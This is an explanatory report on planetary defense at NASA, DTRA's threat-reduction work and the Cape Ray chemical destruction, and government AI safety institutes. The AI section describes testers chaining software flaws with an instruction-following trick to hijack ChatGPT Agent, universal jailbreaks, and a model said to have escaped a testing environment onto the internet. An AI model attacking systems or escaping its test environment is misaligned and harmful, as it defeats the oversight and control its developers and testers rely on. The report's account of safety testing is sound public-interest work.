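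DART's planners also had years to study a target they had chosen. In a real emergency, whether a kinetic impact could work would depend largely on the time available. Suppose a spacecraft changes an asteroid's speed by one centimeter per second. Multiplying that change by time gives a shift of about 315 kilometers after one year and 6,300 kilometers after 20 years, which is close to the Earth's radius of about 6,400 kilometers. A push along the asteroid's direction of travel usually shifts it further because it also changes the length of its orbit around the Sun in time. A small push can therefore be enough if astronomers find the asteroid decades ahead, but it would be nearly useless a year before impact.

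### The 90 percent target

Congress gave NASA a measurable goal for finding asteroids early. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 required the agency to detect 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020. According to NASA's brochure *Planetary Defense Coordination Office* (2017), objects of this size and larger are of greatest concern because an impact would be devastating.

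NASA missed the deadline. It had found an estimated 45 percent by April 2025, up from 24 percent in September 2014. Both figures are estimates because astronomers don't know exactly how many such objects exist and estimate the total from counts in part of the sky.

At the average pace of those years, about two percentage points a year, NASA would reach 90 percent in the late 2040s. It may take longer, because the objects still missing tend to be the hardest to find. The surveys discovered nearly 500 large objects in 2014 but only about 400 in 2024.

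The NASA Office of Inspector General blames the missed deadline on inadequate funding. The search was also technically difficult. Telescopes on the ground found 97 percent of the large objects discovered so far, but they have trouble finding those still undiscovered. Some asteroids are as dark as charcoal, and others stay hidden in the Sun's glare. A space telescope that detects heat can find many of these, because sunlight warms dark asteroids and makes them glow in the infrared. NASA had one such telescope, NEOWISE, but had built it to study stars and galaxies, and it discovered only 215 near-Earth objects before NASA shut it down in August 2024.

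Its successor, NEO Surveyor, will be the first infrared space telescope NASA has designed specifically to discover hazardous asteroids. The idea dates to a 2016 study, but NASA did not give the project the money it requested for fiscal year 2021. For fiscal 2023, the agency projected that the project would need $174.2 million, but it received $90 million. Managers had to postpone work and renegotiate contracts, which added $136 million to the contract costs. The underfunding contributed to a rise in the mission's estimated total cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion and a delay in the planned launch from 2026 to no later than June 2028.

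The telescope was in integration and testing in May 2026, with launch no earlier than September 2027, according to JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026). NASA (2026) announced in October that the telescope's sunshade was ready. The mission must find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 meters within five years. Its goal is to find 90 percent within 12 years, or by around 2040 if it launches on time. The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, funded by the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department, should also find many.

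The target was useful even though NASA will probably meet it about 20 years late. Because it was specific, everyone could see that NASA had missed it, and in 2022 Congress ordered the agency to prioritize NEO Surveyor and report every year until it reaches 90 percent. The inspector general's auditors contrast the target with another of NASA's goals, to "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation on NEO preparation", which has no number or date.

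Unlike BARDA's count of approved products, the target also measures something close to the actual danger. Each time astronomers find a large asteroid and show that it will miss the Earth for the next century, there is one fewer unknown asteroid that could cause a disaster. The number left to find does not grow during the search, because people do not create asteroids.

But the count leaves out smaller objects that could still damage or devastate a city, such as the Chelyabinsk asteroid and 2024 YR4. It also doesn't measure whether anyone could deflect an asteroid after finding it, so an office focused only on the 90 percent figure would have had no reason to fly DART.

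### What the inspector general found

In 2014 auditors found one program executive running a loose collection of research projects. SpaceNews reported at the time that the program's budget had grown tenfold in five years and that the executive made many of the decisions about grants. NASA used the audit to justify creating the office in 2016.

The NASA Office of Inspector General reviewed the planetary defense office again in 2025 and concluded that the same problem largely remained. The planetary defense office still had only one full-time civil servant overseeing it, with help from a contractor and part-time staff. NASA's planetary defense plan contained 42 action items spread across several parts of the agency, and the auditors judged that the office had too few people to track them. Some of the other offices named in the plan didn't know they had a role in it.

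NASA already knew about these problems. Two internal assessments had described them in 2023, but neither had led to changes in funding or staffing by January 2025. NASA never released one assessment because officials expected agency leaders to object.

The auditors trace part of the trouble to the office's position within NASA's science directorate, which exists mainly to explore. Scientists there have tended to value new discoveries about the solar system more than protection against asteroids, and planetary defense has had to compete for money with prominent projects such as the Perseverance rover on Mars. This has begun to change. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, first included planetary defense in their ten-year review of planetary science in the edition covering 2023 to 2032.

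The auditors give this small office much of the credit for DART and for the discovery of more than 26,000 near-Earth objects of all sizes between September 2014 and April 2025. Its unusual structure spares it some of NASA's standard procedures. The universities, laboratories and contractors it pays employ many more people than the office itself, and they can run the telescopes and do the calculations. Long-term planning and arguing for money inside NASA are harder to delegate, and the auditors found the office weakest in these areas.

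The search also depends on equipment the office does not control. NEO Surveyor and the Rubin Observatory could increase detections tenfold, and many of the new objects will need follow-up. The main Goldstone radar antenna can examine only about 40 to 60 near-Earth objects a year because it spends most of its time communicating with spacecraft. NASA planned to close it for maintenance from 2026 through 2028. The other major American radar for this work, at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, collapsed in 2020.

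NASA accepted five of the auditors' six recommendations in full and the other in part. It promised to define a better management structure by March 2026 and to write a long-range plan by March 2027. Budget projections the auditors saw in 2025 showed planetary defense funding dropping sharply after fiscal year 2027, leaving enough to operate NEO Surveyor and continue the searches but nothing for another mission like DART.

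## How does the Defense Threat Reduction Agency join research with work in the field?

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) often has to work on foreign military bases, which requires another government's permission, while NASA can search for asteroids without it. DTRA therefore needs inspectors, interpreters and contracting officers as well as scientists, and the Defense Department brought them together in one agency in 1998. DTRA's best-known program, Cooperative Threat Reduction, helped former Soviet states dismantle missiles and guard nuclear warheads. In 2014 the same program paid for an operation that destroyed about 600 metric tons of Syrian chemicals at sea.

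### Why the Pentagon merged its weapons scientists with its inspectors

The oldest part of DTRA descends from the Manhattan Project. After the Second World War, a military organization took over storing and maintaining nuclear weapons and supported nuclear tests. By the 1990s its successor, the Defense Special Weapons Agency, was the Defense Department's center of expertise on the effects of nuclear and other advanced weapons.

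The treaty inspectors came from the On-Site Inspection Agency, which began work in 1988 under a treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Its staff inspected sites abroad and escorted foreign inspectors around American ones. In about three years they helped destroy nearly 2,700 nuclear weapon systems. They later took on other treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention.

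William Cohen, who became defense secretary in 1997, worried about terrorists getting hold of such weapons. Members of a religious sect had released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway two years earlier, killing 12 people and injuring more than 5,000. The attack influenced Cohen deeply, according to *Creating the Defense Threat Reduction Agency* (Harahan and Bennett, 2002), the agency's official account of its origins. Cohen asked his deputy, John Hamre, to review all the defense organizations that dealt with these weapons.

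Hamre thought the special weapons agency had great technical skill but was stuck in the Cold War. He considered the inspection agency the most creative of the organizations, but it lacked technical expertise. The military services had shown little interest in chemical and biological terrorism, which they thought was too hard a problem.

There was also a practical reason for a merger. Cooperative Threat Reduction had a lot of money but few people. Its directorate had 59 staff when DTRA opened, while the inspection directorate had 763. The special weapons agency was already lending the program contracting officers, and the inspectors had Russian interpreters who knew how to work at Soviet-era bases. In a single agency, the program's managers could use both groups.

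Nuclear specialists objected to the plan because they did not want their agency to lose its independence, and congressional staff objected because they did not want Cooperative Threat Reduction to disappear inside a larger body. Hamre later regretted announcing the merger as part of a cost-cutting reform, because people took it for an attempt to shrink the department. DTRA opened anyway on October 1, 1998, with 2,110 authorized positions and a first-year budget of $1.9 billion. It also absorbed the office that reviewed export licenses for sensitive technology and a small office for chemical and biological defense.

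In spring 1999, soon after it was created, DTRA sent teams to command centers at the Pentagon and in Stuttgart to help choose targets for NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. The teams used software the agency had developed to assess the effects of munitions. Harahan and Bennett rely heavily on interviews with the officials who created DTRA, so their book is better evidence of what those officials wanted than of how well the merger worked.

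### What the agency does now

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) has two official roles, according to its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025). As a defense agency, it runs programs for the whole department, such as treaty inspections and training for foreign partners. As a combat support agency, it develops and fields equipment that military commands have asked for and lends them its experts.

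The agency's research directorate pays for work on detecting, surviving and disabling these weapons. According to the agency's fact sheet, *DTRA RD By the Numbers* (2026), the results include a protective suit from 2022 that is cooler and easier to move in than earlier ones, and a laser technique for telling a nuclear blast from a conventional one at a short distance.

DTRA works to destroy some other countries' weapons, but some of its staff help keep American nuclear weapons safe, secure and reliable. The "threat reduction" in its name therefore doesn't mean general disarmament. Its mission is much broader than the NASA office's, which makes the agency harder to judge by any single number.

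The agency's structure has changed several times. In 2016 it absorbed the Pentagon's organization for countering roadside bombs. On October 1, 2025, it reorganized around J-codes, the numbered divisions that military joint staffs use. The export-license reviewers are no longer part of the agency, and in February 2026 the Defense Department moved them under its acquisition chief (Defense Security Cooperation Agency, 2026).

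### How Cooperative Threat Reduction turned money into dismantled missiles

The program began as an emergency measure. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, the Soviet Union was falling apart with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, according to Harahan's *With Courage and Persistence* (2014), DTRA's history of the program. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar feared that people might steal or sell some of them. In November, Congress passed their amendment, which let the Defense Department use up to $400 million of its fiscal 1992 funds to help destroy, transport, store and safeguard Soviet weapons.

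This was awkward for both sides, because Americans would be paying to help their former main enemy and Russian officers would be opening their bases to the country those bases were built to threaten.

The State Department first negotiated an umbrella agreement with each recipient government to set the legal terms. Russia signed its agreement in 1992. American officials then responded to specific requests from the recipients. The defense secretary's office set the overall plan and budget, and from 1998 DTRA managed the projects and contracts, according to *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, a Congressional Research Service report (Nikitin and Woolf, 2014). The aid included equipment, expert advice and services as well as money. In Russia, the United States took responsibility for some of the dismantling work and the Russians did the rest.

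In the 1990s Russian leaders mostly wanted help getting rid of surplus missiles, bombers and submarines. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, Russian generals asked for help moving hundreds of warheads by rail from operational bases to national storage sites, and for better security equipment there. In 2005 Presidents Bush and Putin agreed in Bratislava to speed up the security work, with a deadline of December 31, 2008, according to Russia Matters.

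In one project in Ukraine, the United States planned to make some payments depend on results. Ukraine had rocket motors left over from its SS-24 missiles, still full of solid propellant, and for years the two governments could not agree on how to dispose of them. Ukraine eventually paid for a plant that washes the propellant out with water. The United States paid to store 160 of the motors safely and planned to buy each casing once Ukraine had emptied it. This was a small use of pull funding in a program that mostly paid for work in advance.

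Destroying chemical weapons took longer. The Defense Department had roughly $1 billion to deal with Russia's chemical weapons and spent most of it on a destruction plant at Shchuch'ye, where Russia stored nearly half of its artillery shells filled with nerve agent. Construction began in March 2003. Both governments hoped to open the plant by the end of 2008, but it began operating in March 2009, too late for Russia to meet its 2012 treaty deadline.

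### How officials checked the work

The department's contracting rules required recipients to let American officials confirm that equipment was working and being used as intended. In June 2001, GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* found that the department's procedures gave reasonable assurance for at least 95 percent of the aid. Less than 5 percent, by value, was in places where Russia did not allow American personnel.

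A later GAO review of the department's *FY 2006 Annual Report on the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* found the information generally accurate but incomplete, because the department had left out a legally required description of where the equipment was and what condition it was in. GAO (2005) had also recommended that officials review each project's performance when it ended and apply the lessons to new ones. The department later began doing this, more than a decade into the program.

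These audits could show that a crane or a fence had gone to the right place, but not whether the aid had made a theft less likely.

### What the program removed

DTRA kept a running scorecard. The table compares the scorecard's figures for January 2013 with the number of strategic weapons the Soviet Union had deployed when it collapsed. Nikitin and Woolf report both sets of figures.

| Weapon | Deployed in 1991 | Removed with American help by January 2013 |
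|---|---:|---:|
| Nuclear warheads | More than 11,000 | 7,613 |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | Nearly 1,400 | 910 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 940 | 695 |
| Heavy bombers | 162 | 155 |

The program also helped eliminate about 692 launchers for land-based missiles and 492 launch tubes on submarines. By fiscal year 2014, Congress had appropriated about $2.4 billion for this part of the work, nearly three-quarters of it for Russia. That comes to about $1.4 million for each missile or bomber in the table, although the money also paid for dismantling the launchers and submarines.

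DTRA counts these warheads as "deactivated", meaning they are no longer deployed on missiles or bombers, but they may still exist in storage bunkers. Cutting up a missile and destroying its silo is harder to reverse than deactivating a warhead.

### Whether it kept weapons from spreading

Nobody knows how many thefts or sales the program prevented. Nunn and Lugar concede in their foreword to Harahan's history that it is impossible to determine what tragedies their program may have averted.

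The evidence is best for Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. When the Soviet Union broke up, they had the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals in the world on their soil. All three gave up the weapons, which was a nonproliferation success, and Nikitin and Woolf say that promises of American money and technical help were among the reasons they agreed.

The effect of American aid is harder to judge in Russia, which had agreed to cut its forces under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. The aid was partly meant to help it do so, but Russia would probably have retired many of the same missiles without help, though perhaps more slowly and with worse security in the meantime. The upgrades to warhead storage are more relevant to theft than the number of missiles destroyed, but Russia kept Americans out of many sites in its nuclear weapons complex and never gave them a full account of its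 biological weapons sites. Officials could count the sites they had improved but didn't know how many dangerous ones remained, whereas astronomers can at least estimate how many large asteroids are left to find.

Measuring success became even harder when the program moved from destroying weapons to training people and improving laboratories. In 2012 a National Academy of Sciences report, which Nikitin and Woolf summarize, advised agencies to set clear, measurable objectives and explain how these would make the United States safer before trying to measure progress. Congress was also uneasy, and for fiscal 2012 it let the department spend only 80 percent of the money for biological projects until the defense secretary had certified facts about their effectiveness.

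### The end of the partnership with Russia

By 2012 Russia could pay for much of the work itself, and its officials complained that Americans had extensive access to Russian facilities while Russians had no similar access to American ones. Some American analysts thought the complaint was fair, because Russia was no longer the bankrupt country that had signed the original agreement. But the department's contracting rules limited how much access it could give up.

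The United States proposed extending the umbrella agreement on largely the same terms, but Russia let it expire in June 2013. A narrower arrangement replaced it, but the Russian defense ministry took no part, so joint work on missiles and warheads stopped. The US Energy Department kept working with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, to secure civilian sites and materials. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, members of Congress questioned whether even this work should continue. By the program's 25th anniversary in 2016, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2016) described the work in Russia as finished.

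The partnership had lasted more than 20 years, through several changes of president in both countries. It depended throughout on Russia's consent, which money from Congress could not replace.

Congress had begun to let the program work elsewhere well before then. The Bush administration first used this authority in 2004, to help Albania destroy its chemical weapons. In 2009 the National Academies proposed a broader worldwide successor. Biological projects grew from less than 10 percent of the program's budget in the late 1990s to more than 60 percent of the request for fiscal 2015. They include safer storage for dangerous pathogens and better outbreak detection. The department dropped the word "threat" from the biological program's name for a time because new partner countries did not like being called a threat.

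Cooperative Threat Reduction now works with partner countries to eliminate weapons, secure materials, and detect and intercept smuggling. DTRA says in its 2025 financial report that it is reshaping the program to fit the administration's review of foreign aid and to have allies carry more of the burden.

### Destroying Syrian chemicals aboard the Cape Ray

In late 2012 American officials feared that the Syrian government would lose control of its chemical weapons during the country's civil war. On December 27 the Threat Reduction Advisory Committee asked what equipment could destroy large quantities of liquid chemicals in a remote and possibly dangerous place, and be available within a year. Cohen had set up this panel of outside experts in 1998 to help keep DTRA working on the right problems. *Field Deployable Hydrolysis System Design and Deployment*, by Blades, gives the most detailed account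 of what followed. Blades directed operations at the Army's Edgewood Chemical Biological Center in Maryland, whose engineers built the equipment.

On January 28, 2013, officials told Edgewood and a joint program office for chemical weapons elimination to demonstrate a suitable method by July 31. The engineers chose hydrolysis, which breaks chemicals down with water, because no other method could be ready in time. They received funding a week later. On February 15, officials expanded the request to a complete system that could be sent abroad, due by July 1.

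The main target was a liquid called DF, an ingredient of sarin. When operators mix DF with water, the water quickly removes the two fluorine atoms from each DF molecule, one after the other, leaving two acids that are dangerous to handle but can't be used as a nerve agent. The operators then adjust the acidity so they can store the waste safely. The system also had to destroy sulfur mustard, a blister agent.

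Each system had to meet a short list of written requirements: destroy at least three metric tons a day with 99.9 percent efficiency, run around the clock, travel by ordinary transport and be ready within ten days of arrival. The 99.9 percent standard came from the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the U.S. Army's *Field Deployable Hydrolysis System* (2014). The engineers based the design on a Maryland plant that had destroyed 1,621 tons of mustard between 2003 and 2005, and reused two of its surplus reactor vessels. They demonstrated the first system on June 27. Each system cost about $5 million, according to Defense Media Network.

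Less than two months later, on August 21, sarin attacks on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people, and possibly more than 1,000. On September 14 Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Planners had expected to set up six systems at two or three sites in Syria, but now they had to do the work elsewhere, and no country volunteered to take the chemicals. Edgewood, DTRA and the Pentagon's joint chemical and biological defense office had raised the possibility of using a ship. In November the U.S. government chose the Cape Ray, a cargo ship from its reserve fleet.

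Workers began installing two systems on December 2, and the ship sailed on January 27, 2014. It then waited more than five months for its cargo. The engineers had designed the equipment for land, so they added braces against vibration and set limits on how far the ship could roll before work had to stop. They also put the equipment inside a ventilated enclosure with carbon filters to contain any leak.

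The crew destroyed 580 metric tons of DF and 20 of mustard in 42 days, from July 7 to August 17. That is an average of about 14 tons a day, more than twice the rate required of two systems. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, watched the work and certified it.

DTRA mostly provided money and planning. It paid for the first prototype, and the joint program office paid for the second and third. DTRA helped fund and plan the installation on the Cape Ray and funded all of the ship's operations. Parsons, one of its Cooperative Threat Reduction contractors, supported the crew with work that did not involve handling the chemicals. Edgewood managed the design and ran the equipment at sea, and American naval forces in Europe had overall responsibility for the mission.

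The agency paid for the prototype with research funding for chemical and biological defense, and for the operation with money from the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. By April 2014 that program had set aside $160 million for destroying Syria's chemical weapons, mostly to prepare the ship and equip international inspectors. The two systems cost about $10 million. A research funder could have paid for the prototype, but it would have needed someone else to pay for the ship.

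The requirements were also more stable than those for VaxGen's anthrax vaccine, which changed in important ways after the company signed its contract. Edgewood's engineers knew how much the system had to destroy and how completely, and people from the same center would have to operate it. Officials tightened the deadline in February, before anyone had built much.

But this was an easier problem than developing a new vaccine. The chemistry was well understood, the Army had already used it on a much larger scale, and the government was both the buyer and the user. The mission also depended on Syria's decision to hand over the chemicals, which came from diplomacy after the Ghouta attack, not from anything DTRA had built.

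Preparing early still made a difference, because officials would have started about seven months later if they had waited for Syria to agree before ordering a prototype. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, told Defense Media Network that the department had been fortunate to prepare for what might happen instead of waiting. The department had seven systems by May 2014 and used two of them on the ship. After the mission, the Army stored the equipment in Maryland in case someone needed it again.

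## What do government AI safety institutes do, and what powers do they lack?

AI safety institutes test models built by private companies, usually with the companies' permission, and report their findings to the companies and to other government officials. Some institutes also publish results. They rarely have powers like those of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which could pay for both a machine to destroy nerve-agent ingredients and the ship that carried it.

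### One evaluation, from agreement to repair

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In 2025 the American institute, then called CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser and carry out tasks for its user.

The testers had access because OpenAI had agreed to it. The institute had announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. OpenAI gave CAISI's staff early access to the agent so they could learn how it worked, and they attacked the finished product after its release. They found two software flaws that at first looked harmless because other protections kept attackers from using them. By combining the flaws with a trick that made the agent follow an attacker's instructions, they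 got past those protections about half the time. A real attacker could have taken over the agent's computer session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI described the work that September and said it had fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

This is about as well as a voluntary test can go, because OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to fix the problem and the repair was quick. A harder case would be a finding that a model could help someone make a pathogen, because the company might have to delay or restrict the product. CAISI could not have ordered OpenAI to do either.

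To test for abilities like that, evaluators often need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers frequently supply one, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to, and a determined user may find a way around the refusal. Testers therefore need to measure what the model can do separately from how well its safeguards hold. Under its official mandate, the center is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page.

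The results can be hard to interpret. A model's score depends partly on its scaffolding, the software around it that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps, so evaluators try several versions to find the best one. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that fails might succeed with better scaffolding. According to IFP, evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

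Specialists from other agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The developer can use the findings to improve its model, but the public learns only what the government or the company chooses to publish. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

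Testers don't need an agreement with the developer to evaluate an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it. But a bad result is harder to act on, because the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks or trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cited this finding in a letter to the commerce secretary and added that in August the model had escaped from a testing environment onto the open internet.

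### The powers most institutes lack

Most institutes can't compel a company to give them a model. A developer can refuse, or provide access too late for a thorough test.

They also can't stop a company from releasing a model. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The president could not easily have changed this alone because, according to the legal analysis site Just Security, a mandatory clearance system would need authority under an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

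Most institutes also cannot commission or buy protective technology on a large scale. If CAISI found that one method of attack defeated the safeguards of every leading model, it could warn the developers, help write voluntary guidelines and do some research of its own. BARDA, in a comparable position, could pay several companies to develop a defense and promise to buy the one that worked. Even IFP's plan for a much larger CAISI sets contracts and grants at only 10 percent of the cost of staff and overhead, mostly to bring in outside expertise. Britain's institute funds more outside work, through a grant program called the Alignment Project.

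The European Union's AI Office has stronger legal powers. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to make changes. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

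So the AI Office is a regulator with its own technical staff. It can order a company to reduce a risk, but the order only helps if someone knows how to reduce it, and the office has no large budget for researching how.

### The American institute from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus more on national security and foreign AI. But two people familiar with CAISI told the publication Transformer that it was still testing and studying models much as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, remained its head of AI safety.

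Under its current mandate, the center is industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. It evaluates American and foreign systems, and looks for hidden malicious behavior in models from rival countries. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing what the mandate calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. This is in tension with its testing work, because staff who are supposed to find faults in American models also have to defend American companies from foreign rules.

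On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On paper, the five agreements gave a very small office access to models from most of the leading American developers. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed a section about the new agreements from its website without explanation.

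CAISI also lost two directors. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became the center's acting head and still held both jobs in November.

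In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes. Concern was growing at the time that people could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

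Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker. But testers can often publish their conclusions without revealing the method. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, supported the administration's security efforts but asked it to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that published results help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

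The pause was partial at first. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July. Khanna complained that its reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the administration had told CAISI to study in its own AI Action Plan. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News.

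### Who controlled releases in June 2026

The executive order that led to the pause, which President Trump signed on June 2, gave other agencies work similar to CAISI's. Budd's letter says the order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. These agencies also decide which models count as "covered frontier models". People who spoke to the Journal said some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

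The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

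The administration did not need any such framework to take a model off the market. On June 12, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners can obtain, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could offer them again from July 1.

CAISI, which belongs to the department that formally made the decision, seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence. It attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

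The next case was OpenAI, which confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Three days later, Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) described these interventions as licensing in practice.

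The government could delay or reverse a release, but this power lay with senior officials, who could invoke export law or pressure a company. They did not have to wait for CAISI's results or explain how they had used them. The FDA, in contrast, both reviews the evidence on a drug and decides whether a company may sell it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls the June system arbitrary because officials acted after release and without clear rules.

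### A closer connection to the White House

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI then became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. At about the same time, leaders of major technology companies signed a voluntary agreement describing four layers of safety controls for advanced AI. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding". By early November the administration had not said how it would check the companies' compliance.

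On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and keep the United States ahead. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The co-leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). They report to Trump and Wiles. Neither that article nor ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) mentions any money for developing or buying safety technology, and without such money the task force isn't a mission agency.

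A week later, The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), The Information quoted an official as saying the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the center. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

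Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make these decisions. Others think the arrangement could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

Some evidence supports each view. CAISI had little influence in June while it was part of the Commerce Department, so its staff might achieve more if they worked closer to the people making decisions. But a White House official helped stop its reports, and an informal arrangement gives staff little protection if they find something unwelcome. The arrangement has not clearly brought more money so far, since the administration had already asked Congress for a larger fiscal 2027 budget before any of these changes became public.

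A law could give the center more stability. On June 25 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in statute as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor, offered an amendment to raise the authorized amount, then withdrew it. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the center out of NIST.

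This would make the center harder for a later administration to abolish, and might help it recruit. It would not require companies to submit their models or act on the results. A broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have the center license independent auditors. Leading developers would have to hire one, but could ignore its recommendations.

### Britain's institute

Britain's institute began in 2023 as a government task force with £100 million, soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, set out to hire researchers who could have worked at leading AI companies, because the government had almost none. Geoffrey Irving, an early recruit who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became the institute's chief scientist. The task force became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023.

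The British institute has several times CAISI's budget and seems to have more influence, though it also lacks direct regulatory powers. Transformer reports that it contributes to regulators' work and is a partner of the National Cyber Security Centre. The documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, since some of its findings could be classified or unpublished.

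The institute's work has most clearly led to changes in particular products. In 2025 its testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI said some of them led to engineering fixes. The institute has also published Inspect, free software for running evaluations that other testers can adapt.

Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that testers found universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards, in every system they examined. However, finding one for biological misuse took about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the institute's testing.

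The British institute is also close to its head of government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. So a link to political leaders doesn't have to silence a testing body. For CAISSI, much depends on whether its staff can publish findings that the White House would prefer to keep private.

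### Institutes in other countries

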